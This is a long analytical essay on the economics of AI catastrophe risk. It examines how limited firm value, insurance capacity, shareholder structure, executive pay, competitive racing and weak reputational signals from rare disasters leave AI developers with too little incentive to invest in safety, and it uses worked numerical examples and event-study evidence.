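Trout had earlier argued that judgment-proofness was the AI industry's main problem, and was surprised to conclude that it was not. A company is judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages it owes. Trout asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Trout thinks they would not, and gives more weight to the race for market share, to overconfidence, and to the problem that when one company pays for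 safety research, its rivals also benefit.

But Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could cover it, not as an estimate of the worst that could happen. The finding also doesn't apply to small developers such as Mistral, which was worth about $6 billion in Trout's figures.

### What insurers and investors have been told

Insurance would not raise the ceiling by much. Trout puts the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at around $1.1 trillion, and they also need it for fires, storms and car crashes. Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must file before selling shares to the public. It said a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include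 human extinction*.

Anthropic also told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that some of its own people share this concern. Existential risks are those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Trout regards them as clearly uninsurable on the private market, but expects that preventing smaller catastrophes would also make the largest ones less likely, to the extent that they share causes.

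These warnings are not estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. Companies going public commonly list many risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and doing so helps protect them if investors later sue. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company described what its shareholders could lose from AI but not the harm its products could do to everyone else. In the notation used here, the filing covers L at length and says very little about h. A prospectus is meant to inform investors about risks to their investment, so even an unusually frank one does not tell the public how large the gap between L and h is.

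### What victims could collect

The owners' possible loss, V, deters a developer, but victims could collect much less than V because most of it is expected future profit. If a disaster drives away customers, or governments order the models to be switched off, the developer never earns those profits and cannot pay them out as damages.

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz, and its share sales then raised another $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes. The total, about $250 billion, is roughly a seventh of the company's market value.

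An AI developer may have few other assets to sell to compensate victims. Anthropic rents most of its computing power. Trout points out that an AI startup's other assets are mostly algorithms, brand and the knowledge of its staff, which lose much of their value when the company fails. Staff can also leave for a competitor, because California does not enforce agreements that forbid this. The developer may also be unable to sell a model that has just caused a disaster. Victims of an OpenAI model might be able to claim more hardware, because OpenAI buys its own chips and servers more often than Anthropic does.

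Victims would have to share the money with other creditors. Anthropic has $6.2 billion of debt, as Ortutay reports, and has committed by contract to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure over the coming years (Mowshowitz puts the figure nearer $800 billion). Its suppliers could not claim all of that, since they could rent the computers to someone else. PitchBook describes a contract with xAI that either side can end on 90 days' notice.

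Suppose the suppliers claim $300 billion, the victims claim $2 trillion, and neither has priority. Both groups would then receive about 11 cents on the dollar from the $250 billion. The victims would get $217 billion, even though the owners had lost $1.75 trillion.

Victims recover more if the business survives. A bankruptcy court can give them shares in the reorganised company, which is how asbestos victims came to own much of the manufacturer Johns Manville. Johns Manville could still sell its other products, but an AI developer that sells one family of models might have less to fall back on.

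The gap between the two amounts matters more for compensation than for deterrence. Applying Shavell's original model to Anthropic, using only the assets that victims could reach, would understate what the company's owners have at stake by a factor of about seven.

### A ladder of harms

Hurricane Katrina, which did $125 billion of damage, is the smallest harm in this comparison. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020), by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers, gives an estimate near the middle of the range. Slightly less than half of the $16 trillion was lost output, and the rest was the value they placed on early deaths, lasting illness and worse mental health. They counted only the United States, and assumed that the pandemic would be largely under control by the autumn of 2021.

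Governments use a *value of a statistical life* to price deaths when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It is based on what people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that figure for 2024. At that value, a million deaths come to $13.7 trillion.

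| Event | Harm | Harm compared with Anthropic's $1.75 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | 7% |
| One million deaths | $13.7 trillion | 8 times |
| COVID-19 in the United States | $16 trillion | 9 times |
| Extinction, counting the 8.2 billion people now alive | $112,000 trillion | 64,000 times |

The last row should not be taken literally. What people would pay to avoid small risks is a poor guide to valuing the certain death of everyone, and people in poorer countries can afford to pay less. At an average of $1 million a life, the loss from extinction would still be about 4,700 times Anthropic's value, and neither estimate of that loss counts the generations who would never be born.

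Harm would exceed Anthropic's value at about 14 times the damage of Hurricane Katrina, or at about 128,000 deaths. The threshold is about 91,000 deaths for OpenAI and about 142,000 for SpaceX. Even if Alphabet were worth as much as Apple, its threshold would be 372,000 deaths, which is less than half the number of Americans who died of COVID-19.

Anthropic would have enough cash left to pay the victims of an accident that did less than about $250 billion of harm, if other creditors were not paid first. Between $250 billion and $1.75 trillion, many victims might go unpaid, but the survival motive could still make the owners careful enough. Above $1.75 trillion, the ceiling applies. For a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, the exponential form used earlier implies a level of risk about nine times the efficient one.

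Courts would also usually award less for a death than the official value of a life, because damages mostly compensate the family for lost income and support. The US government's fund for families after the September 11 attacks paid about $2 million per death on average. At that rate, a million deaths would cost a developer $2 trillion in damages, about 15% of the $13.7 trillion of harm. A developer worth $5 trillion could pay those damages in full and still have too little reason to prevent the deaths, unless the reputational penalty made up the difference.

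The most a developer could lose may rise further. Anthropic's value has grown about 29-fold since Trout's figures, and another ninefold increase would bring it level with Cutler and Summers's estimate. But investors value these companies more highly because they expect more capable models, which could probably do more harm as well. For pandemics and attacks on infrastructure, it isn't clear whether the companies' value or the potential harm is growing faster. For extinction, this hardly matters because no company could be worth enough to match the harm.

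### Shareholders who own everything else too

Many people invest through funds that hold shares in nearly every large listed company. A severe catastrophe would reduce the value of all those holdings, so these investors could lose much more than their stake in one AI developer. Madison Condon made a similar argument about climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), where a fund that owns shares in both an oil company and the companies that climate change would harm has a financial reason to want less oil produced.

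For investors who own the same percentage of every company, the condition for taking care becomes

s < Δp × (V + F)

where F is the fall in the value of all other companies, and s and Δp are as before. Suppose those companies are worth $100 trillion and would permanently lose 10% of that. F would then be $10 trillion, and with Anthropic's $1.75 trillion the total would be $11.75 trillion. That is nearly three-quarters of the harm done by a pandemic like COVID-19. For investors like these, the ceiling at V would be far too low.

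Share prices are a poor guide to human losses, however. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by about a third in five weeks in early 2020, but by August it had passed its previous peak. Covid-19 was still killing large numbers of people, yet an investor who had held on had lost nothing. F was therefore close to zero, even though the pandemic did trillions of dollars of harm.

Diversified investors also gain from faster AI development. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies bought about $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public sale, according to EconoTimes. A catastrophe could damage these companies' own large businesses, but several of them sell the chips and computing power that AI developers need, so they also profit when Anthropic expands quickly.

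Diversified investors do not run Anthropic. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that its founders will largely control it through a special class of share for as long as enough of them stay. An index fund could ask Anthropic to spend more on safety but could not force it to.

An investor who fears that an AI developer will go bankrupt can sell their shares, which lowers the developer's share price. But an investor who fears that AI will kill everyone gains nothing by moving money from Anthropic into government bonds, because the bonds would be worthless too. Share prices may therefore reflect the risk of extinction less than any other risk.

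### Managers paid in shares

Paying managers in shares gives them the same incentives as the owners, including a limit on how much they can lose. Suppose a manager holds $1 billion of stock in a developer worth $1.75 trillion. Releasing a new model has a 99% chance of raising the company's value by 5%, and a 1% chance of destroying the company and doing $20 trillion of harm. The manager's expected gain is $49.5 million and expected loss is $10 million, so the release looks attractive to the manager even though the expected harm to everyone is $200 billion.

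Stock options make the incentive worse. An option is the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Its holder gains if the share price rises, but the option cannot be worth less than zero, whether the price falls slightly or the company collapses.

Managers have a reason to be more careful than investors such as pension funds, because most of their wealth may be in a single company. Evidence from the 2008 financial crisis suggests that this is not enough. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), found that banks did no better in the crisis when their chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders', and perhaps did worse. The executives lost a great deal on their own shares, which suggests that they misjudged the danger, and owning shares gives managers little reason to avoid a risk they don't see.

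Managers can also take money out before anything goes wrong. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, had received about $1.4 billion and $1 billion respectively from bonuses and share sales since 2000. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million shares in Anthropic's November offering, worth some $2 billion, and no longer have that money at stake in the company.

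### Founders and staff who would suffer the catastrophe

A person can lose more than money. An engineered pandemic or an AI system outside human control could kill AI developers and their families, and V does not limit how much they would mind that.

For catastrophes just above the ceiling, this adds very little. If a disaster killed a million people at random, a particular founder would have about a 1 in 8,200 chance of being among them. Founders of AI companies are also richer and better protected than most people, so their chance may be lower.

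Extinction is different because nobody would escape it. Yet some people who take this risk seriously are building the technology. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes an Anthropic researcher who quit, warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague who put the odds of extinction at more than 10%. If fear for their own lives were enough to stop people, it would probably stop them at those odds.

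Competition is part of the explanation. Suppose two founders would each gain $5 billion by building a powerful system, and each would pay $40 billion to avoid the catastrophe it might cause. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if only one builds and 15% if both do. The table shows the first founder's expected gain or loss.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Founder holds back | $0 | −$4 billion |
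| Founder builds | +$1 billion | −$1 billion |

The founder does better by building whether or not the rival builds. The rival faces the same choice, so both build, and each ends up $1 billion worse off than if neither had. Each has enough personally at stake to want an agreement, but not enough to stop alone.

Anthropic's position looks similar. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow down on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic wants other limits to apply across the industry.

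Founders may also believe that their company makes the world safer. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% with their company in the race and 21% without it has both selfish and unselfish reasons to continue. This belief is convenient, and every developer can hold it. One of them could be right, but they can't all be more careful than the rest.

The people who build AI may be those who worry least about it. Trout lists overconfidence and the *winner's curse* among the industry's problems. In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Similarly, if ten equally informed teams estimate how dangerous a system is and only the most optimistic go ahead, the builders will tend to underestimate the danger. Resignations can have the same effect, because when worried researchers leave, those who remain are less worried on average.

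Staff who stay can still put pressure on a company, since so much of its value depends on them. Trout cites November 2023, when more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave after the board removed Altman. Altman returned within days. The episode suggests that staff can put a large part of V at risk very quickly, although these employees used that power to bring back a chief executive rather than to demand that the company take more care.

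Even if founders could trust each other to hold back, they would count only their own share of the harm. If the risk in the example were 1% when both build, each founder would lose $400 million in expectation and gain $5 billion, so both would want to go ahead. If the catastrophe were extinction, that risk would mean 82 million expected deaths.

Some founders may care about those deaths in themselves, and that concern isn't limited by how much money they could lose. Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against the public's. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in the company who help choose its board. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting the public. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the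 trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. But Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's prospectus understates how much the company would sacrifice for safety. Outsiders have little way of knowing how much it would sacrifice until it faces a real test.

### When owners expect the state to step in

Owners will expect to lose less than V if they think the government would save their company. Trout calls it *charity hazard* when expected government aid weakens the incentive to avoid a loss. A rescue becomes more plausible as a developer grows, because its failure would hurt suppliers, lenders and pension funds. According to Stan, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei in October 2026 that Anthropic's listing could bring risk into the financial system. Growth may therefore raise V while making the owners less likely to lose all of it.

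Guarantees of this kind change behaviour. Reint Gropp, Christian Gruendl and Andre Guettler, in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (2014), studied German savings banks that lost their state guarantees after a legal challenge. The banks responded by turning away their riskiest borrowers.

But a government can save a business without saving its owners. When the US government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took a stake of almost 80%, and the existing shareholders lost most of their money. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. A government that thought the company's models vital to national security might keep them running and leave the shareholders with very little.

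A rescue would also have to be likely and generous to reduce the owners' expected loss by much. If Anthropic's owners expected a 30% chance of keeping half their money, their expected loss in a catastrophe would fall from $1.75 trillion to about $1.49 trillion. Even that chance may be optimistic, since voters would probably resent paying shareholders whose company had just caused a disaster. A rescue seems more likely after a financial failure that killed nobody.

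Government help for the victims is much more likely. After a large catastrophe, the government would probably pay for medical care and rebuilding, as it does after hurricanes, whether or not the developer survived. Unless the government later recovered the money from the company, taxpayers would bear the cost, and the owners would have no additional reason to prevent another catastrophe.

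## Why rare and delayed failures barely move reputations beforehand

Customers can't reward the most careful AI developer unless they can tell which one it is. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19, so every developer has the same clean record on such disasters, however much it spends on care. A clean record is very weak evidence of safety when the disaster is rare.

### What a clean record reveals

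Suppose customers think a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careless developer causes a catastrophe once every 100 years on average and a careful one once every 1,000 years, so the yearly risks are about 1% and 0.1%. If those rates are constant, the chance of going t years without a catastrophe is e^(−0.01t) for a careless developer and e^(−0.001t) for a careful one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, multiplies the odds that the developer is careful by the ratio of those two chances. Customers who start from even odds therefore arrive at

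odds of careful to careless = e^(0.009t)

After five clean years the odds are only 1.046 to 1, because both kinds of developer would probably have got that far.

| Clean years | Belief that the developer is careful | Careless developers that would have caused a catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51% | 5% |
| 20 | 54% | 18% |
| 100 | 71% | 63% |
| 327 | 95% | 96% |

Customers would have to wait about 327 years to be 95% sure, and nearly every careless developer would have had its catastrophe before then.

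Common failures are much more informative. The developer whose assistant sometimes deleted files had a 30% chance of a bad episode each year without extra testing and a 5% chance with it. Five years without an episode would raise the belief that it does the extra testing from 50% to 82%, and ten years would raise it past 95%. A clean record can also rule out extreme carelessness fairly quickly. If the careless developer's risk of catastrophe were 10% a year instead of 1%, 30 years would be enough to reach 95%.

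Because a clean record is weak evidence of care, customers have little reason to pay more for it. Suppose they would together pay $10 billion a year more for a developer they knew to be careful than for one they knew to be careless. Five clean years would raise what they would pay by only about $112 million a year. A careless developer with a clean record would receive the same $112 million, and 95% of careless developers would still have one, so the record hardly rewards care. The remaining incentive is the much larger loss after a failure. A single catastrophe would cut customers' confidence that the developer is careful from 51% to about 9%, and they would pay about $4.2 billion a year less.

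Engineers who build safety-critical software have known about this problem for decades. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer who starts with no idea how often a system fails. After any period without a failure, this observer should expect an even chance of one within the same length of time. Five years without a failure would therefore leave even odds of one in the next five. Airliners are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours, or more than 100,000 years, to have even odds of another billion.

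Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not always by enough. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in avoiding deaths and injuries. Existing test fleets would have taken tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. AI models have far more users than those fleets had cars, but the 1% yearly risk in the example already counts every copy and every user. Pooling the records of ten developers for five years would raise the belief to 61%, but only if all ten were equally careful, in which case customers would have no reason to prefer one over another.

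### Records that mislead

A clean record can also mislead the people who run a risky system. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

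*Challenger* was lost on the space shuttle's 25th flight. NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers had put it at about 1 in 100. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should have been only 56% confident in the managers' estimate after 24 successful flights. Officials gave those successes much more weight. Feynman found that they often accepted a known risk because earlier flights had survived it, and that their standards for approving a launch gradually slackened. The shuttle programme eventually lost two of its 135 flights, close to the engineers' estimate. AI developers could make the same mistake and take less care because nothing has gone wrong yet.

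The example with two developers also assumes that a developer's risk stays the same for centuries. But AI developers replace their models often, and a record is mostly evidence about the models that produced it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that engineers probably can't use data from earlier versions of machine-learning software to support a claim about a new version, because they can't explain well enough how the models work. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) treats even a change of season, with the same vehicle driving around the same city, as a reason to reassess how much the vehicle's record is worth.

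Suppose a developer replaces its model every two years on average, and each new model is as likely to be careless as careful, whatever the last one was like. Customers would then never be more than about 50.5% confident that the current model is careful, even after a thousand clean years. This is too pessimistic if careful companies tend to stay careful, because customers can then learn about the company as well as the model from its record, though still no faster than in the table.

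Records may also leave out important details, such as the type of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a car's safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, raising two false alarms and missing two real dangers. If the log shows only four failures, nobody can tell how many were false alarms and how many were missed dangers. The paper found that such coarse data can make software look much safer than it is, even when an assessor tries to use the data cautiously. A count of AI incidents that mixes rude answers with attempted break-ins would have the same weakness.

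### Markets that learn from breakthroughs or breakdowns

The simple example treats carefulness as fixed, but firms choose how careful to be, and they may choose differently once they have a reputation to protect. In *Reputation for Quality*, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2013) model a firm that chooses whether to invest in quality. Customers see neither the quality nor the investment. They pay according to how likely they think it is that quality is high, and that belief is the firm's reputation. Quality lasts until a change in technology makes it obsolete, and the firm's investment at that moment determines whether the new quality is high or low.

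In one version of the model, customers learn from breakthroughs that only a high-quality firm can produce, such as a successful drug trial. A breakthrough is worth most to a firm with a poor reputation because its reputation has the most room to rise. Firms with poor reputations therefore invest, while firms with very good ones stop investing until their reputations decline.

In the other version, customers learn from breakdowns that only a low-quality firm suffers, such as exploding batteries. A firm with a good reputation loses the most from a breakdown, so firms invest while they are trusted and stop when they are not. Reputations then drift towards one extreme or the other. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn point to a study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu, in which sellers who received negative feedback became more likely to receive more of it and to leave the site. Expectations can also be self-fulfilling.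 If customers assume that a firm has stopped investing, its reputation can fall however well it behaves, so it has no reason to invest.

Catastrophe prevention looks like the breakdown case, because no event announces that a catastrophe failed to happen. The model then predicts that the best-known developers will take the most care and that obscure or disgraced ones will take little. But even the most trusted firm invests only if breakdowns are frequent enough. Set its yearly revenue at 1 and the yearly cost of investing at c. It will invest only if

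[λ/(i + λ + μ)] × [μ(1 − c)/i] > c

where i is the interest rate, λ is how often technology makes the old quality obsolete, and μ is how often a low-quality firm suffers a breakdown. When μ is close to zero, the left side is too.

For example, with an interest rate of 5% and a technology that changes every two years on average, a fully trusted firm will spend up to 79% of its revenue to keep quality high if a low-quality firm suffers a breakdown about every three years. It will spend up to 15% if breakdowns come once in 100 years, and up to 1.8% if they come once in 1,000 years. In the model, the investment is worth making at any cost up to 91% of revenue. A firm that would lose all its customers after a breakdown may therefore still refuse to pay for a worthwhile precaution, because it expects the breakdown to be so far off.

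That calculation assumes that a breakdown proves the firm's quality was low. But a careful AI developer could also be unlucky, so customers might excuse a firm they already trust. In the example with two developers, if customers were 99.9% sure that a developer was careful, a catastrophe should reduce their confidence only to 99%. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that when news is ambiguous in this way, firms with near-perfect reputations stop investing. Real customers would probably be less forgiving after a disaster that killed many people, so this effect may be weaker than the model implies.

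The same companies also sell capability, which customers learn about mostly from breakthroughs. A developer whose new model beats its rivals on a difficult test gets credit within days. In a later model, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2022), in *A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics*, show that a firm in such a market loses revenue and eventually leaves if it goes too long without a breakthrough. Trout similarly argues that, for many AI developers, falling behind competitors is a more obvious threat to survival than a rare and uncertain liability. A developer can expect spending on capability to bring a visible return fairly soon, whereas customers would see no change if its spending prevented a catastrophe.

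### Imitating skill by hiding a chance of disaster

Investors who choose a fund manager face a similar problem. In *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) proved that no pay scheme based only on a manager's past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. An unskilled manager can copy a skilled manager's returns by taking a hidden risk of losing everything.

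An earlier version, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), explains how. The manager puts the investors' money in government bonds and sells contracts that pay out if the stock market falls below a certain level, which is like selling insurance against a crash. The buyers' payments raise the fund's value 10% above what the bonds alone would be worth. If the market falls that far, the payouts wipe out the fund. If the contracts are fairly priced, the chance of that is about 9% a year, so on average the manager adds nothing.

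Even so, the manager has about a 39% chance of lasting ten years with a perfect record. A common fee is 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of the profits. On a fund that starts with $100 million, an unskilled manager could expect to collect more than $40 million in fees over those ten years, about half of what a skilled manager would earn.

Foster and Young also found that the usual remedies don't work. Holding back the bonus for ten years still leaves the unskilled manager with an expected final payment of $43.3 million, because the fund's faked growth makes up for the chance of losing the bonus. Another remedy is to require a deposit that managers forfeit after bad results. But skilled managers could earn high returns by investing that money themselves, so a deposit large enough to drive out unskilled managers would drive them out too.

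An AI developer that skips safety work can release models sooner and more cheaply, which may look like better management. The careless developer in the example is also more likely to last five years than the unskilled fund manager, with a 95% chance compared with 62%. The developer need not intend to deceive anyone. Foster and Young note that investors fare much the same whether a manager is a fraud or has mistaken luck for skill, and the same seems true of a developer that sincerely believes its models are safe.

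The parallel is imperfect. A fund manager can set the hidden risk precisely by choosing which contracts to sell, but a developer that cuts its testing budget doesn't know how much danger it has added, and may not gain much time or money. An AI developer's product is also useful, unlike the unskilled manager's fund, so customers may get good value even from a careless company. And a fund's investors lose their own money when it collapses, whereas much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who never chose the developer.

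The proof also assumes that investors see only returns. Foster and Young suggest that skilled managers could get around this by revealing their positions and strategies. Outsiders can already test an AI model directly once it is on sale, which is more than most hedge fund investors can do with a fund. But outsiders usually see much less of how the developer trained the model, or of models the developer uses only internally.

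### The effective penalty

If the record earns a careful developer almost nothing in advance, its financial incentive comes from what it would lose after a catastrophe. That can be well below firm value V. The public may never trace the harm to the firm, the loss may come years later, and the firm may keep many of its customers. Multiplying these together gives

effective penalty = q × d × r × V

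where q is the chance that people trace the catastrophe to the firm, d is the value today of a dollar lost at that later date, and r is the share of firm value that disappears once they do.

A harm is hard to trace to its source when many companies contributed to it. An investigator might find the person who released a pathogen without learning which model, if any, helped to design it. Even when AI is plainly involved, people may blame the company that deployed the model rather than the one that trained it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes that they do. Under this assumption, a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice suffers the damage to its reputation, and the AI developer suffers none directly. The developer still has some reason to invest in safety, because travel agencies will pay more for a safer model, but it may invest too little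 because it doesn't receive the full benefit. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks, where this incentive would be weaker because a travel agency can't easily tell which model is less likely to cause a pandemic.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. At an interest rate of 5%, a loss a little over seven years away is discounted to 70% of its size. Investors in a risky technology company may want a return closer to 10%, and at that rate the same discount takes less than four years.

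The invented developer from the worked example is worth $2 trillion and could cause a catastrophe that does $20 trillion of harm. Suppose there is an even chance that people trace the catastrophe to the company, that it would lose 40% of its value if they did, and that the delay reduces this loss to 70% of what it would otherwise be.

| Included in the penalty | Penalty | Spending on care | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Multiple of the efficient risk |
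|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full firm value | $2 trillion | $7.8 billion | 0.1% | 10 |
| Chance of tracing (0.5) | $1 trillion | $6.4 billion | 0.2% | 20 |
| Delay (0.7) | $700 billion | $5.7 billion | 0.29% | 29 |
| Share of value lost (0.4) | $280 billion | $3.9 billion | 0.71% | 71 |

The developer now spends half of what it would spend if it expected to lose everything, and less than a third of the efficient $12.4 billion. The expected harm rises from $20 billion to $143 billion. These amounts depend on the exponential form of p(x), but for any smooth p(x), the developer would stop spending when another dollar would still prevent about $71 of expected harm.

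The adjustments matter even more for smaller firms. A developer worth $200 billion would spend $3.2 billion on care if it expected to lose everything. The same three fractions reduce its effective penalty to $28 billion, so it spends nothing on care.

The figure of 71 comes from invented fractions and could be lower. If courts took whatever the firm had left after losing trust, r would be 1, the penalty would be $700 billion and the remaining risk would be 29 times the efficient level. The delay should also include only the time between the harm and the firm's loss, because society may discount a catastrophe that is years away too. If all of the delay came before the catastrophe, the multiple would fall from 71 to 50.

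Multiplying averages can also be misleading, because an obvious catastrophe would probably be quicker to trace and more damaging to the company. Suppose half of catastrophes are obvious, with q = 0.9, d = 0.9 and r = 0.7, and the other half are obscure, with q = 0.1, d = 0.5 and r = 0.1. The averages are still 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, but the expected penalty doubles to $572 billion and the multiple falls to 35. Nearly all of that penalty comes from the obvious catastrophes, so a developer choosing which kind of risk to reduce would have very little financial reason to work on the obscure kind.

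### What tests and policies would have to show

Customers can also judge a developer by its published test results and safety policies, and by outsiders' attempts to make its models misbehave. This evidence can be much stronger than a clean record. Suppose careful developers pass a certain audit 95% of the time and careless ones only 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, passing it would raise a customer's belief that a developer is careful from 50% to 95%, the same increase that 327 clean years would produce. Even passing a mediocre audit, which 90% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones pass, would be as strong evidence as about 45 clean years.

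Better evidence could largely solve the problem of learning which developers are careful, if careless developers really did fail. A published safety policy probably does little to distinguish them, because a careless company can copy a careful one's wording. Having a policy reveals even less where a law such as SB 53 requires one. Proof that a company had followed its policy when doing so was expensive, for instance by holding back a profitable model, would be harder to fake.

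A useful test would also have to measure the risk of catastrophe directly. A model's accuracy, or how rarely it insults people, may have little to do with whether it would help someone build a pathogen. Developers can train a model to do well on a known test without making it safer elsewhere. Testers would need to examine every version in use, including those the company runs only internally, and publish failures as well as passes.

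Evidence about a company's methods has limits too. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded every time so far. If an observer starts with no view of how good the method is, then after n successes out of n the chance that the next use succeeds is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

By Laplace's rule of succession, a developer with five successes has a 1 in 7 chance that its next product falls short. The real chance is probably higher, because the rule assumes that each product is much like the last and that observers know the earlier ones succeeded. The second assumption is doubtful for AI, since a model that has not yet caused a catastrophe may still have been dangerous.

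Combining several kinds of evidence helps most when they don't all miss the same problems. For example, an observer might think a developer is 50% likely to be careful before it passes three audits, each of which careful developers are three times as likely to pass as careless ones. If the audits' errors are independent, the three passes raise that probability to 96%. If all three audits miss the same problems, the first pass raises it to 75% and the other two add nothing.

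*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI systems of uncertain quality, concludes that even a basic badge can steer people away from bad systems if low ratings reliably identify those systems. The ratings measured accuracy, which testers can check by asking a system many questions, but nobody can check a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of catastrophe that way.

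Even with a perfect audit, customers would have little reason to pay to prevent harm to third parties. Cutting the yearly chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.1% would prevent $180 billion of expected harm a year. If the developer's customers would bear 2% of the harm, the improvement would be worth only $3.6 billion a year to them. Each customer would also be tempted to let the others pay, because one who switches to a safer but more expensive developer pays the full price difference and barely changes the risk.

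## What firms have lost after disasters and misconduct

The worked example assumed, for illustration, that a developer loses 40% of its value once people trace a catastrophe to it. Economists have measured what real companies lose when news of fraud, pollution or a deadly accident comes out. They find large reputational penalties when a company cheats its customers or investors, but a company that harms other people seems to lose little beyond what courts and regulators make it pay.

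### How an event study works

Most of this evidence comes from *event studies*, which estimate how much a piece of news changed a company's share price. The researcher uses past prices to work out how the shares normally move with the market, then compares their actual return around the announcement with the return the market would predict. The difference is the *abnormal return*:

AR = R − (α + βRm)

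where R is the return on the company's shares that day, Rm is the return on the whole market, β is how strongly the shares usually move with the market, and α is their usual return when the market is flat. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, estimate α and β from the 260 trading days before the announcement. They then add up the abnormal returns over three days, starting the day before the news.

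Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a β of 1.2 and an α of zero. On the day a scandal breaks, the market rises 1% and the company's shares fall 3%. Given the market's rise, the expected return was 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −4.2%, or a loss of $420 million. If the company must pay $100 million in fines, damages and repair costs, the remaining $320 million is the estimated reputational penalty.

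The reputational penalty is calculated by subtraction, so any error in the other figures carries over into it. If investors expect a bigger fine than the company ends up paying, the difference is counted as lost trust. So is the profit a company loses when it has to stop an illegal practice. If rumours pushed the share price down before the announcement, the estimate of the penalty is too small.

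The method also needs a share price, so it can't be used on a private company such as OpenAI. It works badly for a disaster large enough to pull down the whole market, because the benchmark falls too.

Event studies also can't include firms that nobody caught. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen in 2002 to estimate how many there are. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine their books closely. Comparing the frauds found at these firms with those found at other firms suggests that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. If a fraud would cost a firm 3% of its value when exposed, the firm's expected loss beforehand is only about 1%.

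### Fraud against customers and investors

In an influential early study published in 1993, the economists Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott examined 132 cases of alleged or proven corporate fraud from 1978 to 1987. The companies lost an average of $60.8 million in market value, according to the University of Washington, where Karpoff taught. Fines, restitution and other legal costs accounted for only 5.5% of that loss, or about $3.3 million. Karpoff and Lott attributed the rest to lost sales and higher costs.

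Some of that fall may have had nothing to do with trust. If a company has exaggerated its profits, its shares are overpriced and would fall once investors saw the true figures, even if everyone still trusted the managers. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The cost to firms of cooking the books*, separated this correction from the loss of trust in a study of all 585 firms that American securities regulators had pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002.

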